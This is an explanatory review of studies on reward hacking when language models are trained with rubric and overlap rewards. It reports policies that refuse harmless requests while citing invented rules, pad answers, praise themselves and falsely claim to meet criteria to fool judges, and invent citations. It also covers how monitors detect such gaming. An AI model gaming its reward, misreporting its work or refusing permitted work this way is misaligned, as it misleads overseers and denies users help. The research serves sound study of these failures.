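As in the experiments on sums, the error rate before training did little to predict what followed. In medicine, the judge mistakenly gave credit in about one verdict in ten before training, but by the end, nearly two-thirds of the new credits were undeserved. Part of this rise could occur simply because the policy runs out of genuine improvements. But the training judge's reward kept climbing toward the end of the run, after the policy had stopped improving. Training with this weak judge did improve the policy at first, raising the reference judges'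 reward from 0.25 to 0.38, but that reward then slipped to 0.36.

HealthBench scores, which a different model graded, followed the same pattern. Under the weak judge, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. Under the strong judge, it reached 0.319 and kept nearly all of the gain. Larger policies, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, had the same problem under the weak medical judge, as their exploitation rates also started near 39% and climbed by about 25 percentage points.

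Mahmoud and colleagues checked the reference judges against medical and scientific experts on about 3,200 labeled criteria per domain. They used macro-F1, which averages a judge's performance on criteria the experts marked as met and on those they marked as unmet. The reference judges scored between 79 and 81 out of 100, the strong training judge about 80, and the weak training judge about 75. Because the reference judges scored no higher than the strong judge, some of the 15–21% of credits they rejected in the strong medical run may have been deserved. But a credit counted as mistaken only if all three reference judges rejected it, which keeps the estimate of mistaken credits low.

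### Three kinds of mistaken credit

The team used a language model to classify the 53,447 mistaken credits from all four runs and found three types that were about equally common. One of the study's medical criteria illustrates the difference. It requires a reply to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, leading to hemodilution (thinner blood).

In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit to a reply that met only part of a criterion, such as one that described the change in plasma but never mentioned hemodilution. In 35%, it credited something the reply had only implied. For example, a reply might say that mild anemia is normal in pregnancy without giving the reason. In the remaining 29%, it accepted a loose match, such as a general passage about how pregnancy affects the blood.

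The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportions of each type were nearly the same in both domains and throughout training. A stronger judge therefore makes the same kinds of mistake less often. A simple precaution against the first type is to split compound criteria so that each one covers a single requirement.

*MetaRubric* (2026) describes "vacuous credit", in which a judge gives a high score to empty assurances or generic safety advice although the required content is missing. In tests that deleted the relevant passage from a reply, the judge sometimes still gave the credit. Removing such a credit could turn a reply's advantage from positive to negative. Shan and Shao describe a simpler exploit, in which the reply just states that it has met the criterion.

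### Knowing when to stop

Running three leading models on every criterion is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also looked for a warning sign that requires no judge. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the policy's prompt and had it write ten replies per question. They then measured how probable the policy found those replies with the rubric in view and without it:

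Δ = ℓ(without the rubric) − ℓ(with the rubric)

Here ℓ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). Δ is normally negative because the policy was given the rubric when it wrote the replies. As Δ approaches zero, the policy's ordinary replies become more like the ones it would write with the rubric.

Across the four runs, the correlation between Δ and the reference judges' reward ranged from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, Δ peaked partway through training and then leveled off or fell. The training judge's own reward peaked at or near the last checkpoint in every run, so it gave no signal to stop early. In the weak-judge medical runs, stopping when Δ peaked lost at most 0.13 percentage points of the reference judges' reward, compared with 0.45 to 1.81 points when stopping at the peak of the training judge's reward.

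The untrained model scored 0.75 with the reference judges on medical prompts when it could see the rubric. After training, its best score under the weak judge was 0.38 when it couldn't see the rubric. The model could already write most of what the rubric required, and training taught it to do some of this without seeing the rubric.

But Δ measures only how closely the policy's habits match the rubric, not whether the rubric is any good. In the strong-judge runs, the gap kept closing until the end, as a developer would hope, yet the final model from the medical run was worse than the original by most other measures.

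### When the judge is right and the rubric is incomplete

To look for gaps in the rubric itself, the team compared the original model with the final one from the strong-judge medical run on 500 prompts. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared the replies without the rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. They also rated each model's replies from 1 to 7:

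| Quality, rated without the rubric | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved. Training with a stronger judge did less damage. In a separate comparison over the course of training, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one, and in science by 1.65 and 0.31 respectively. Even in the best of the four runs, science with the strong judge, the trained model won only 37.6% of the comparisons.

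The likely explanation is what the rubrics reward. The researchers classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight went to presence criteria, which a reply satisfies by containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Only 8.6% went to absence criteria, which a reply satisfies by avoiding something, such as an error or a fabricated detail. This imbalance is hard to avoid because a rubric writer can list the facts an answer should mention but can't list every way it might mislead.

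During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share for absence criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%. These are the easiest criteria in the rubric to satisfy, because a policy can append the same disclaimer to every medical answer. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which proposes hiding a random part of the rubric at each training step, gives a similar example of a policy that satisfies "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary, regardless of the content.

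Replies grew from an average of 2,086 characters to 5,778, and the number of false claims grew with them. For a given prompt, the checkpoints that satisfied more presence criteria tended to write longer replies (a correlation of 0.53) with more false claims (0.20). The share of claims that were false showed no such relationship. This suggests the policy made more errors mainly because it made more claims. An extra false claim is still harmful to a reader with a medical question, even if several true ones come with it.

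Other evidence suggests that coverage matters more than length, although a judge that simply favored long answers could produce the same growth. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), all six judges tested gave higher scores to longer answers to the same question. But across answer sheets by different writers, those averaging about 230 characters per answer scored 0.875 and those averaging about 520 scored 0.868. The judges gave credit for covering criteria, and length helped only when the extra words covered more of them.

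*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to the same clinical cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's median answer length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900. Both models' rubric scores rose with length, although no one had trained them to write more. A developer whose policy's rubric score rises along with its answer length should therefore check whether simply asking for more detail would have achieved the same gain.

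The Scale AI study has several limits. Its evidence about presence criteria is correlational, because the researchers did not retrain a policy with differently weighted rubrics. They trained each configuration only once, so they could not measure variation between runs. The reference judges are language models, which may share blind spots with the training judges. For the comparison without rubrics, the researchers also instructed the judges to pay special attention to false claims and to mark down padding, which is reasonable but puts long answers at a disadvantage. On HealthBench prompts, the same trained model did better, and its overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

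### Missing criteria or a bad sum?

Two later studies changed the reward and so provide better evidence of cause. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same starting model and collection of medical prompts. The model trained with a standard rubric reward won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original. They then used a reward that combined coverage with precision, defined as the share of the reply's sentences that are both necessary and factually correct. The new model covered about as many criteria and won 68.0% of comparisons.

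The standard reward led to padding for the same reason as the access-rule checker that ignored irrelevant features. The improvement is probably somewhat overstated, however, because Ryu and colleagues took their comparison prompt from the Scale AI study, so the judge's criteria were much the same as those of the new reward.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes much of the problem to adding up the scores for each criterion. In a weighted sum, a reply can make up for missing the most important criterion by satisfying several trivial ones. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics three times with different random seeds. Its average coverage on HealthBench rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote to test whether a reply gets the key decision right fell from 54.1 to 26.0. In response to "My baby has a fever", the trained model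 wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, one of which was that the reply not bury the referral to a doctor in verbose text.

The researchers could see this incentive before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and scored them again. Naming a relevant item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important piece of advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it. Any developer can run this test on a rubric with few resources. *RubricArmor* (2026) also tries to find and repair a rubric's defects before training.

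Length was a symptom rather than the cause, since cutting the answers by 42% did not change the physician-criteria score. When the researchers grouped the same criteria, without rewording them, and gave credit only if a reply met every criterion in a group, the policy recovered a third of the loss. Having the judge score the whole list at once recovered nearly 40%. This fits the results of Gunjal and colleagues, whose best method also had the judge give one overall score instead of adding up separate marks.

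Neither change recovered most of the loss, so the sum can't fully explain it, and the rubric's omissions probably contributed too. The untrained model's baseline score of 54.1 also overstates how good its answers were, since it came partly from cautious answers that failed most of the rubric's other requirements.

### Where rubrics did not lead to padding

A policy pads its answers when that is the easiest way to meet the criteria, but sometimes a short answer is easier. In *ACTG-ARL*, Hu, McKenna and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to write abstracts of biology papers that matched eight specified attributes, such as the research area and the organism studied. The model learned to write a single sentence that mentioned what was needed, which a length limit would not have prevented. One such sentence scored eight out of eight, though it was clearly not an abstract.

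*Health-SCORE* (2026) found that rubric training shortened medical answers from an average of 683 tokens to 364 with the study's own rubrics and 425 with rubrics written by people. The researchers warn that shorter answers don't rule out other shortcuts, such as templates.

The domain also matters. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* trained policies in four domains and had two judges, neither shown a rubric, compare them with the untrained model. The table gives the share of comparisons that the untrained model won.

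| Domain | Judge: DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Judge: GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing and dialogue, the domains closest to tone, both judges preferred the trained policy, and in writing they did so almost every time. This is the best evidence so far that a rubric can improve qualities that have no answer key, but it is hard to confirm because the comparison included no human readers and two language models can both favor the style that rubrics reward. In science, the same two judges gave nearly opposite verdicts on the same pair of models, so a developer using only one judge would have had no reason to doubt the result.

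## Do models learn to flatter the judge or invent justifications?

A padded answer contains some of what the rubric requires, but a policy can also raise its score with text that is useless to the reader, such as praise for its own reply, a claim to have met every criterion, or an invented reason for not doing the task. Researchers saw models learn all three in 2025 and 2026. The reward clearly caused some of this behavior, but the form it took often depended on what the model had learned earlier. Nobody has yet shown that the reward causes fake citations.

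### Self-praise and the first countermeasures

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AdvancedIF*, trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large model from Meta, to follow complicated instructions, with a rubric as the reward. In early experiments, the model began to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed", and the judge scored these replies higher than they deserved. These remarks misled the judge about the reply itself, whereas the judges in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* mostly inferred too much from what a reply said about its subject.

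The team trained the judge on verdicts from human experts, which raised its agreement with other expert verdicts from 0.515 to 0.728 (an F1 score, where 1 is perfect). They also added two criteria to every rubric, requiring that the reply contain no oddities such as long self-evaluations and that its last sentence not be cut off.

In this experiment, a reply earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise. A single line of self-praise could lose a reply its whole reward, whereas in a weighted sum it would lose only a small share. He and colleagues report that the new criteria solved the problem, but their evidence is a comparison of sample replies, and they don't report how often self-praise appeared with and without the criteria.

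*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), by Huang and colleagues, used more than 10,000 rubrics to train for qualities such as tone and creativity. The model gamed the rubrics in ways that included sycophancy, which means flattering or agreeing with someone to please them. The researchers analyzed the replies and wrote "defense rubrics" that penalized such behavior. Like the added criteria in *AdvancedIF*, these rubrics target exploits people have already noticed.

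### A judge with a known bias

In an ordinary training run, nobody knows exactly which biases a judge has or when the policy discovers one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL that adds a bias on purpose. The policy, Qwen3-4B, earns

reward = c + 0.5 × b

where c is a judge's ordinary rubric score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the reply and 0 if it doesn't. A reply with a rubric score of 0.4 and the feature earns 0.9, which beats a reply that scores 0.8 without it. Because the researchers recorded c separately, they could see when the policy began to trade quality for the bonus.

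The researchers tested four features: particular words, polite phrases such as blessings, praise for the reply itself, and a fixed format. They did a separate run for each feature on medical conversations from HealthBench and on instruction-following tasks from VerInstruct. They counted gaming as starting at the first step where the average bonus and the share of top-scoring replies containing the feature had both passed their thresholds. They tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the starting step that came up most often.

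The table covers the six runs with gaming. Its final column gives HealthBench scores for the medical runs and scores on IFBench, an instruction-following test, for the others.

| Training data | Feature with a bonus | Gaming began at step | Odds ratio | Test score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | (before training) | – | – | 42.8 |
| Medical | None | – | – | 47.4 |
| Medical | Polite phrases | 68 | 1.02 | 43.2 |
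| Medical | Particular words | 91 | 0.91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 | 36.1 |
| Instructions | (before training) | – | – | 31.7 |
| Instructions | None | – | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 116 | 1.09 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | 301 | 0.86 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 | 23.7 |

The odds ratio is the odds that a successful reply has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does, measured over the first 60 steps, before any gaming. For example, if 5.6% of successful replies and 10% of unsuccessful ones contained self-praise, the ratio would be 0.53.

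Within each dataset, the policy discovered features with higher ratios sooner. The researchers suggest that when good replies often contain a feature, training for quality also makes the feature more common, which gives the policy more chances to find the bonus. Self-praise was more typical of bad replies, so early training discouraged it. In the experiments on sums, rare triggers that came with worse answers tended to disappear. Self-praise had a similar disadvantage but still took over after more than 450 steps, so a developer who stopped the run at step 400 would not have seen the problem.

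The bonuses for polite phrases on VerInstruct and for a fixed format on HealthBench produced no gaming. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that these features are rare in those tasks and that the policy might have found them with much more training. Self-praise appeared late, so this is plausible, and a short run without gaming is weak evidence that a judge is safe.

Once the policy discovered a feature, it usually began using that feature much more often within 100 steps. The format bonus on VerInstruct was the exception, probably because the format was harder to write. When asked for each feature directly, the untrained model produced the format in 66% of attempts and each of the other three in at least 95%.

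Self-praise also did the most damage. On HealthBench, the self-praising policy finished more than 11 points below the one trained without a bonus and nearly 7 points below its starting score. Arena-Hard, a general benchmark in which a judge compares pairs of replies, did not reveal the problem in the VerInstruct runs. The self-praising policy scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the policy trained without a bonus. The researchers suspect that some of the gaming happened to suit the benchmark's judge.

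These experiments show what a small model does when a judge favors self-praise, but not how strongly real judges favor it. A bonus of 0.5 is large. The researchers also tried bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 in some settings, and the features with lower odds ratios still took longer to discover.

### Finding the step where gaming began

CHERRL can also test methods for detecting gaming, because the point at which gaming starts is known. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that reads a training log containing prompts, replies, rubrics and total scores, but not the split between rubric score and bonus. The agent compares early and late replies, guesses which feature the policy is exploiting, measures how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which the exploitation began.

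Across the six runs with gaming, the better version of the agent was off from the reference step by a total of 120 steps, an average of 20 per run. Most of that error came from the fixed-format run, where the behavior emerged so gradually that the reference itself could fall anywhere from step 301 to step 443. A general-purpose coding agent using the same underlying model was off by 198 steps in total. Simpler monitors, which judged samples from each step separately, missed the gaming altogether in three of the six runs. Giving these monitors the scores did not help.

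A single self-praising reply can look harmless, and the pattern becomes obvious only when someone compares that reply with others from earlier in training. The researchers ran the agent on completed logs, each with one planted bias. All six runs contained gaming, so the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a run without gaming. A real judge may also have several biases at once, which would make the pattern harder to isolate.

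### Claiming that the work is done

In *AdvancedIF*, the false claims came with an attempt at the task. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) found a policy that often made such claims instead of doing the work. They trained models on science questions from RubricHub, a collection the Scale AI study also used, and compared two ways of preparing a model for reinforcement learning.

In the first version, a larger model was given the rubric and told to write answers that would maximize the rubric score, and the policy learned to imitate those answers. In the second, called on-policy distillation, the policy wrote its own answers. At each word, it learned to match the probabilities that the larger model, given the rubric, assigned to the possible next words. Both versions then went through reinforcement learning with the same judge, Qwen3-32B.

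After 600 steps, a phrase matcher flagged claims to be correct or to meet the rubric in 75.2% of the first version's replies and 1.7% of the second's. When asked to derive a formula in statistical physics, the first version described a derivation without giving it. Its reply also included claims that it was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. The judge gave it full marks. The second version wrote out formulas and received 0.648.

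The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged replies, with instructions not to give credit for claims alone and to quote the supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed the credit if the quotation was missing from the reply or was only a heading or a request for an answer. The first version's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, and the second's from 0.894 to 0.889.

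Nearly all of the first version's drop came from the judge's second reading, which lowered the average to 0.422 before the quotation check. The judge could therefore recognize most of the empty claims when instructed to look for them. A developer could use the stricter instructions during training, but a policy trained against them might learn to exploit a different weakness.

The regrading probably exaggerates the gap between the two versions, because the judge applied the stricter rules only to flagged replies, and the second version had very few. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini applied similar rules to every reply on held-out questions. The 7-billion-parameter models scored 0.815 with imitation and 0.829 with distillation, and the 3-billion-parameter models scored 0.682 and 0.735. Those replies may come from other points in training, or GPT-4o-mini may be too lenient. Either way, distillation's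 advantage is much less certain than the regraded scores suggest.

The false claims also weakened the training signal. After 600 steps, 41.2% of groups had all eight replies to a prompt receive full rubric credit, so the rubric did not reward a real derivation more than a false claim in those groups.

Wang, Shi and colleagues suspect that the larger model's answers contained some claims of compliance alongside real content. The policy would have learned both by imitation, and reinforcement learning could then have strengthened the claims whenever the judge mistook them for evidence that a criterion was met. In another run, the researchers asked the larger model for complete answers without telling it to maximize the score. This time the policy learned to write instructions for an answer. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it told the reader to "provide a quantitative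 example" and discuss performance, and the judge awarded 30 points out of 30. By step 896, a rule for detecting such outlines flagged 42.6% of replies, although it could also flag legitimate advice. Regrading lowered the average score from 0.677 to 0.362.

Changing the imitation data therefore changed the exploit but didn't remove the judge's weakness. The same weakness would matter if a model were rewarded for reporting honestly on its own conduct, because such a report consists entirely of claims.

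Judges can invent justifications too. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, showed judges pairs of summaries with true, false or meaningless labels attached. The labels influenced both the judges' choices and the reasons they gave, although the summaries were the same. The labels had less influence when judges had to write down their evidence, with quotations, before scoring. In the regrading above, the judge scored each criterion and quoted the evidence in the same pass, so asking for the quotations first might make that method stricter.

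### When other judges accept the invention

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case where a stronger judge failed to expose the gaming. Their standard of quality was GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge in the Scale AI study, which rated about 164,000 replies. They used those ratings to train some smaller judges that scored replies immediately and others that first reasoned in writing, which they had learned to do from GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning.

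Policies trained with immediate judges followed the usual pattern, earning nearly perfect scores from the judge that trained them while their scores from GPT-OSS-120B rose and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty or a set of rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B. With reasoning judges, the score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after about 700 to 1,000 steps.

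Measured by the usual standard, agreement with GPT-OSS-120B on a fixed set of replies, the judges gave little hint of this difference:

| Judge | Agreement (maximum 100) | Result of training with it |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Score from GPT-OSS-120B fell |
| Immediate, 14B | 87.8 | Score from GPT-OSS-120B fell |
| Reasoning, 8B | 89.3 | Score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising |
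| Reasoning, 4B | 85.9 | Score from GPT-OSS-120B kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8B, without GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning to learn from | 86.0 | Score from GPT-OSS-120B fell |

A policy based on Llama-3.1-8B earned rising scores by learning to decline harmless requests, cite an invented rule against them, and add a favorable assessment of its own refusal. The researchers inspected more than 100 replies, and all of them did this. The judge, GPT-OSS-120B, gave these replies high scores even after the researchers rewrote its instructions several times to describe the trick. Requiring the judge to quote the requested content from the reply might work better, because a refusal doesn't contain any.

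The exploit also worked on a judge from another developer. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's replies to those of a fixed Gemini model about 90% of the time. That placed the 8-billion-parameter policy above Gemini 2.5 and just below OpenAI's o3. On the harder general prompts, the policy scored only 39%. A second policy, trained with a judge that compared replies in pairs, scored 86% on those prompts with a related strategy of adding requirements the user had never stated. GPT-4.1 tended to treat these requirements as genuine and mark down the competing reply for missing them.

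A likely explanation is that the small reasoning judges acquired GPT-OSS-120B's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that learned to fool the small judge could also fool the large one. This fits the last row of the table, where training with a reasoning judge that hadn't learned GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning produced ordinary gaming. It doesn't fully explain why GPT-4.1 was vulnerable, although models from different developers may share some weaknesses. The starting model mattered too, since the policies trained from two Qwen models did much worse on Arena-Hard.

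For behaviors without ground truth, this is a more serious problem than padding. The reference judges in the medical study at least detected that the trained policy had become worse, whereas here two capable models approved replies that a person could dismiss at a glance. A rubric that rewards refusals for giving reasons could similarly encourage models to invent reasons.

### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

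A citation makes an answer look well supported, and a checker that doesn't look it up can't tell whether it's real. Training that rewards this appearance could teach models to invent sources. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) registered a test of this idea before collecting any data.

The test used 900 questions about US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third concerned well-known works, a third concerned real but obscure ones, and a third had no correct citation. Twelve models answered them, four from each of three families (two from Tulu 3 and one from OLMo 2). The four were the base model, the model after imitation training, the model after preference training, and the final release. Naboulsi checked more than 40,000 citations against databases, using a judge with web search for the uncertain cases.

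For obscure works, the estimated share of answers with a fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models to 56.7% in the final models. Part of this increase is because base models rarely cite anything. The OLMo base model included a citation in 5% of its answers, while its final version did so in 76%.

The registered prediction was more specific. If models invent citations only because they can't recall real ones, they should behave similarly on obscure and unanswerable questions. If training rewards fabrication, Naboulsi expected fabrication to rise most steeply for obscure works, where a real citation exists but the model is unlikely to know it. This did not happen. The odds of fabrication rose only 1.09 times as fast per stage for obscure works as for well-known ones, and the 95% interval of 0.98 to 1.21 includes 1, which would mean no difference.

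With 12 models, the study had only a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size. Adding three more models raised that chance to 83%, and the ratio fell to 0.93, slightly in the opposite direction from the prediction. This is some evidence against the prediction, but it doesn't rule out every version of the reward explanation.

Changing only the prompt produced the clearest finding. Asking for at least two citations raised the fabrication rate from 34% to 74% in models with any training after the base stage, but lowered it from 9% to under 1% in base models. Asking the trained models for a long answer without mentioning sources had a much smaller effect, so length wasn't the main cause of the increase. The drop in base models is less dependable, because a fourth base model, added later, fabricated more when asked for citations.

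This pattern is equally consistent with a model that learned to produce whatever looks well sourced and one that learned to follow instructions but cannot check its own references. Naboulsi acknowledges that the study can't distinguish between the two, and concludes that the fake citations may be reward hacking but that this is unproven.

Naboulsi also tested whether a naive checker would encourage the behavior, by training a simple preference model on surface features of citations, such as their number and format, but not on whether they were real. It scored the final OLMo model's answers above the base model's in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, the figure fell to 52%, so the preference was almost entirely for more citations. Rewarding citations without checking them is therefore a bad idea, but this result doesn't show that the developers of these models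 did so.

A simple classifier could also distinguish fabricated citations from real ones by reading a model's internal activations. It scored 0.886, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, on the one model Naboulsi examined for this, an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3. A classifier trained on general true and false statements scored 0.434, no better than chance. The first result suggests a way to detect fabrication without looking up every source, but it doesn't mean the model represents a citation as fake.

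The fabrication rates are uncertain. Checked against Naboulsi's hand labels, the automated procedure detected 78% of the fabricated citations, and 22% of the citations it flagged as fabricated were not. The differences between models and prompts are more reliable than any single percentage.

### How much comes from the reward?

The evidence that reward caused the behavior is strongest for self-praise. CHERRL changed only the bonus, and self-praise became dominant when it earned more reward. The reasoning-judge study also supports the view that reward shapes behavior, because policies that started from the same model learned different strategies under different judges.

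How often models claimed to satisfy the rubric depended on both the reward and their earlier training. With the same rubrics and judge, these claims appeared in three-quarters of replies from one starting point and almost none from the other, so the reward alone can't explain the difference. But the claims became much more common during reinforcement learning, so imitation can't fully explain them either. Six hundred steps may also be too few to conclude that the distilled policy won't start making such claims, since self-praise took more than 450 steps to appear when a judge rewarded it directly.

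Most of the increase in fake citations came during imitation training, before any reward was used. Compared with the base models, the odds of fabrication were about 10 times as high after imitation training and 17 times as high after preference training, and the final stage left them unchanged. On the statistical model's logarithmic scale, imitation accounts for about four-fifths of the rise. Preference training may have contributed the remaining fifth, but Naboulsi compared finished models and did not vary what the training rewarded. Settling the question would require training copies of the same model with two different rewards, one that counts citations and one that also checks whether they exist.

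## Is similarity to a model answer a safer reward?

A judge that sees only the reply can give a high score to one that merely claims to succeed. One remedy is to reward replies for resembling a reference answer. Self-praise then adds little to the score, because the reference doesn't contain any. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, using references limited the length of replies and sometimes trained a model about as well as a learned reward model did. But results were poor when the references were no better than what the model could already write, and policies still learned to inflate the score.

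### How overlap becomes a reward

BLEU, a score from machine translation, measures how much of the reply also appears in the reference. With the usual equal weights it is

BLEU = B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where p₁ is the share of the reply's words that occur in the reference, p₂ the share of its two-word sequences, and so on up to four. Repeating a word doesn't help, because each word earns credit only as often as it occurs in the reference. These shares measure precision, so a very short reply could score well by containing only safe words. The brevity penalty B prevents this. It is 1 when the reply is longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, where r is the length of the reference and c that of the reply. A reply half as long as the reference keeps only 37% of its score.

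ROUGE, which comes from summarization, measures recall, or how much of the reference appears in the reply. The ROUGE-L variant measures the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between.

BERTScore compares words by meaning instead of spelling. A language model turns each word, in its context, into a list of numbers called an embedding, and words used in similar ways get similar embeddings. BERTScore pairs each word with the word in the other text that has the most similar embedding, then averages the similarities. A simpler method compares a single embedding of the whole reply with a single embedding of the whole reference.

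Any of these numbers can serve directly as the reward in GRPO, but the choice between precision and recall matters. Suppose the reference is "I did not run the tests", a short reply is "I did not test it", and a padded reply is "I did not test it, but I read the code and it should run fine".

| Reply | Matching words | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
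| Padded | 5 of 15 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.48 |

The padding gets credit for "the" and for "run", even though "run" has a different meaning there. A recall reward would score the padded reply higher, despite its unsupported reassurance. F1, which combines precision and recall, would score the short reply higher.

F1 can still reward some padding. It equals 2m / (a + b), where m is the number of matches and a and b are the lengths of the two texts, so adding a word raises the expected score whenever its chance of matching is greater than half the current F1. For the short reply, that threshold is 27%. Only two of the ten added words matched, so the padding lowered the score, but four matches would have raised it. The lower a policy's score, the more likely it is that a guessed word will raise it.

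### Why researchers gave up on overlap

Researchers used to train translation and summarization models only to predict the next word of a human text, then evaluate them with word-overlap scores such as BLEU and ROUGE. In the mid-2010s, several groups used reinforcement learning to train on those scores directly, and the models began to produce text that contained relevant words but wasn't fluent. As Gehrmann recounts, researchers first tried combining the overlap reward with ordinary next-word training or adding handwritten rewards. They later turned to scores that compare meaning and, from 2020, increasingly to reward models trained on human preferences.

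### The return of BLEU

In *BLEUBERI*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried BLEU again with modern models and better references. They first tested whether it could predict human preferences on 889 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. For each prompt, they had other language models write references and counted the reply with the higher BLEU score as the winner. With five references, BLEU matched the users' choices 74.2% of the time. The figure was about 76 to 78% for two learned reward models and 65.1% for always choosing the longer reply.

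The references had to be good. A single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave over 72% agreement, but one from a model with half a billion parameters gave 60.9%, worse than choosing by length. References much longer than the replies also did poorly, probably because most of their word sequences had no match in the replies.

The researchers then trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, which had not been trained to follow instructions, on the 5,000 prompts where its BLEU scores were lowest. The table gives its average score on four benchmarks, as judged by GPT-4.1 mini.

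| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 34.3 |
| Random reward | 35.3 |
| BLEU reward | 44.6 |
| Learned reward model | 45.9 |
| Imitation of the references, one pass | 40.0 |
| Imitation, as many steps as the reward runs | 45.8 |

The random reward, a comparison needed for the disputed mathematics results, added almost nothing here, so BLEU did carry real information. But imitating the same references for the same number of steps worked slightly better, so most of the value probably came from the references themselves. On a smaller Qwen model, BLEU did worse than both the reward model and the longer imitation run.

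Chang and colleagues found no clear sign that the BLEU-trained model gamed its reward. About 27% of its replies opened with "Certainly!", a habit often blamed on over-optimization, but fewer than 1% of the references contained the word, so the reward can't explain the habit. The researchers suspect that GRPO amplified a tendency already present in the Qwen models. On an automatic fact-checking score, the BLEU-trained model beat the one trained with a reward model on two of three question sets and about matched it on the third.

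Evidence from human raters is more limited. Two of the study's authors compared 120 pairs of replies, one from the BLEU-trained model and one from the model trained with a reward model, without knowing which was which. One rated the BLEU-trained model's reply at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other did so in 52.5%. Both figures include ties, so the second rater preferred the reward-model version in the remaining 47.5%.

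### When the references are worse than the model

A month later, Li, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation*, found much less benefit from rewarding overlap. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on questions and writing tasks with four rewards. Two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, and the third was a learned preference model that saw no reference. The fourth was PrefBERT, a small model they had trained on 19,000 examples to rate a reply against a reference on a five-point scale.

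| Reward | GPT-4's rating (1–5) | Human rating (1–5) | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 |
| Preference model, no reference | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 |
| Imitation of the references | 2.59 | 1.93 | 146 |

The policy trained without references reached the maximum reply length by step 60. GPT-4 rated it highest of the trained policies, but the human raters, who were four of the authors, rated it well below the starting model. None of the three rewards that used a reference led to this kind of padding. This is the strongest argument for using a reference when a developer relies on a judge to evaluate the final model.

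The policies trained with ROUGE-L and BERTScore as rewards, however, barely improved on the starting model. When asked to categorize a list of AI technologies, they gave a generic definition of each instead. The ROUGE-L policy also repeated itself nearly twice as often as the starting model. Its reward rose by only 0.05 over the whole run, so ROUGE-L may score good and bad replies too similarly to teach the policy much. It is hard to tell how large PrefBERT's advantage is, because at least one of the published figures must be wrong. Its overall human rating is lower than its rating on each of the three datasets.

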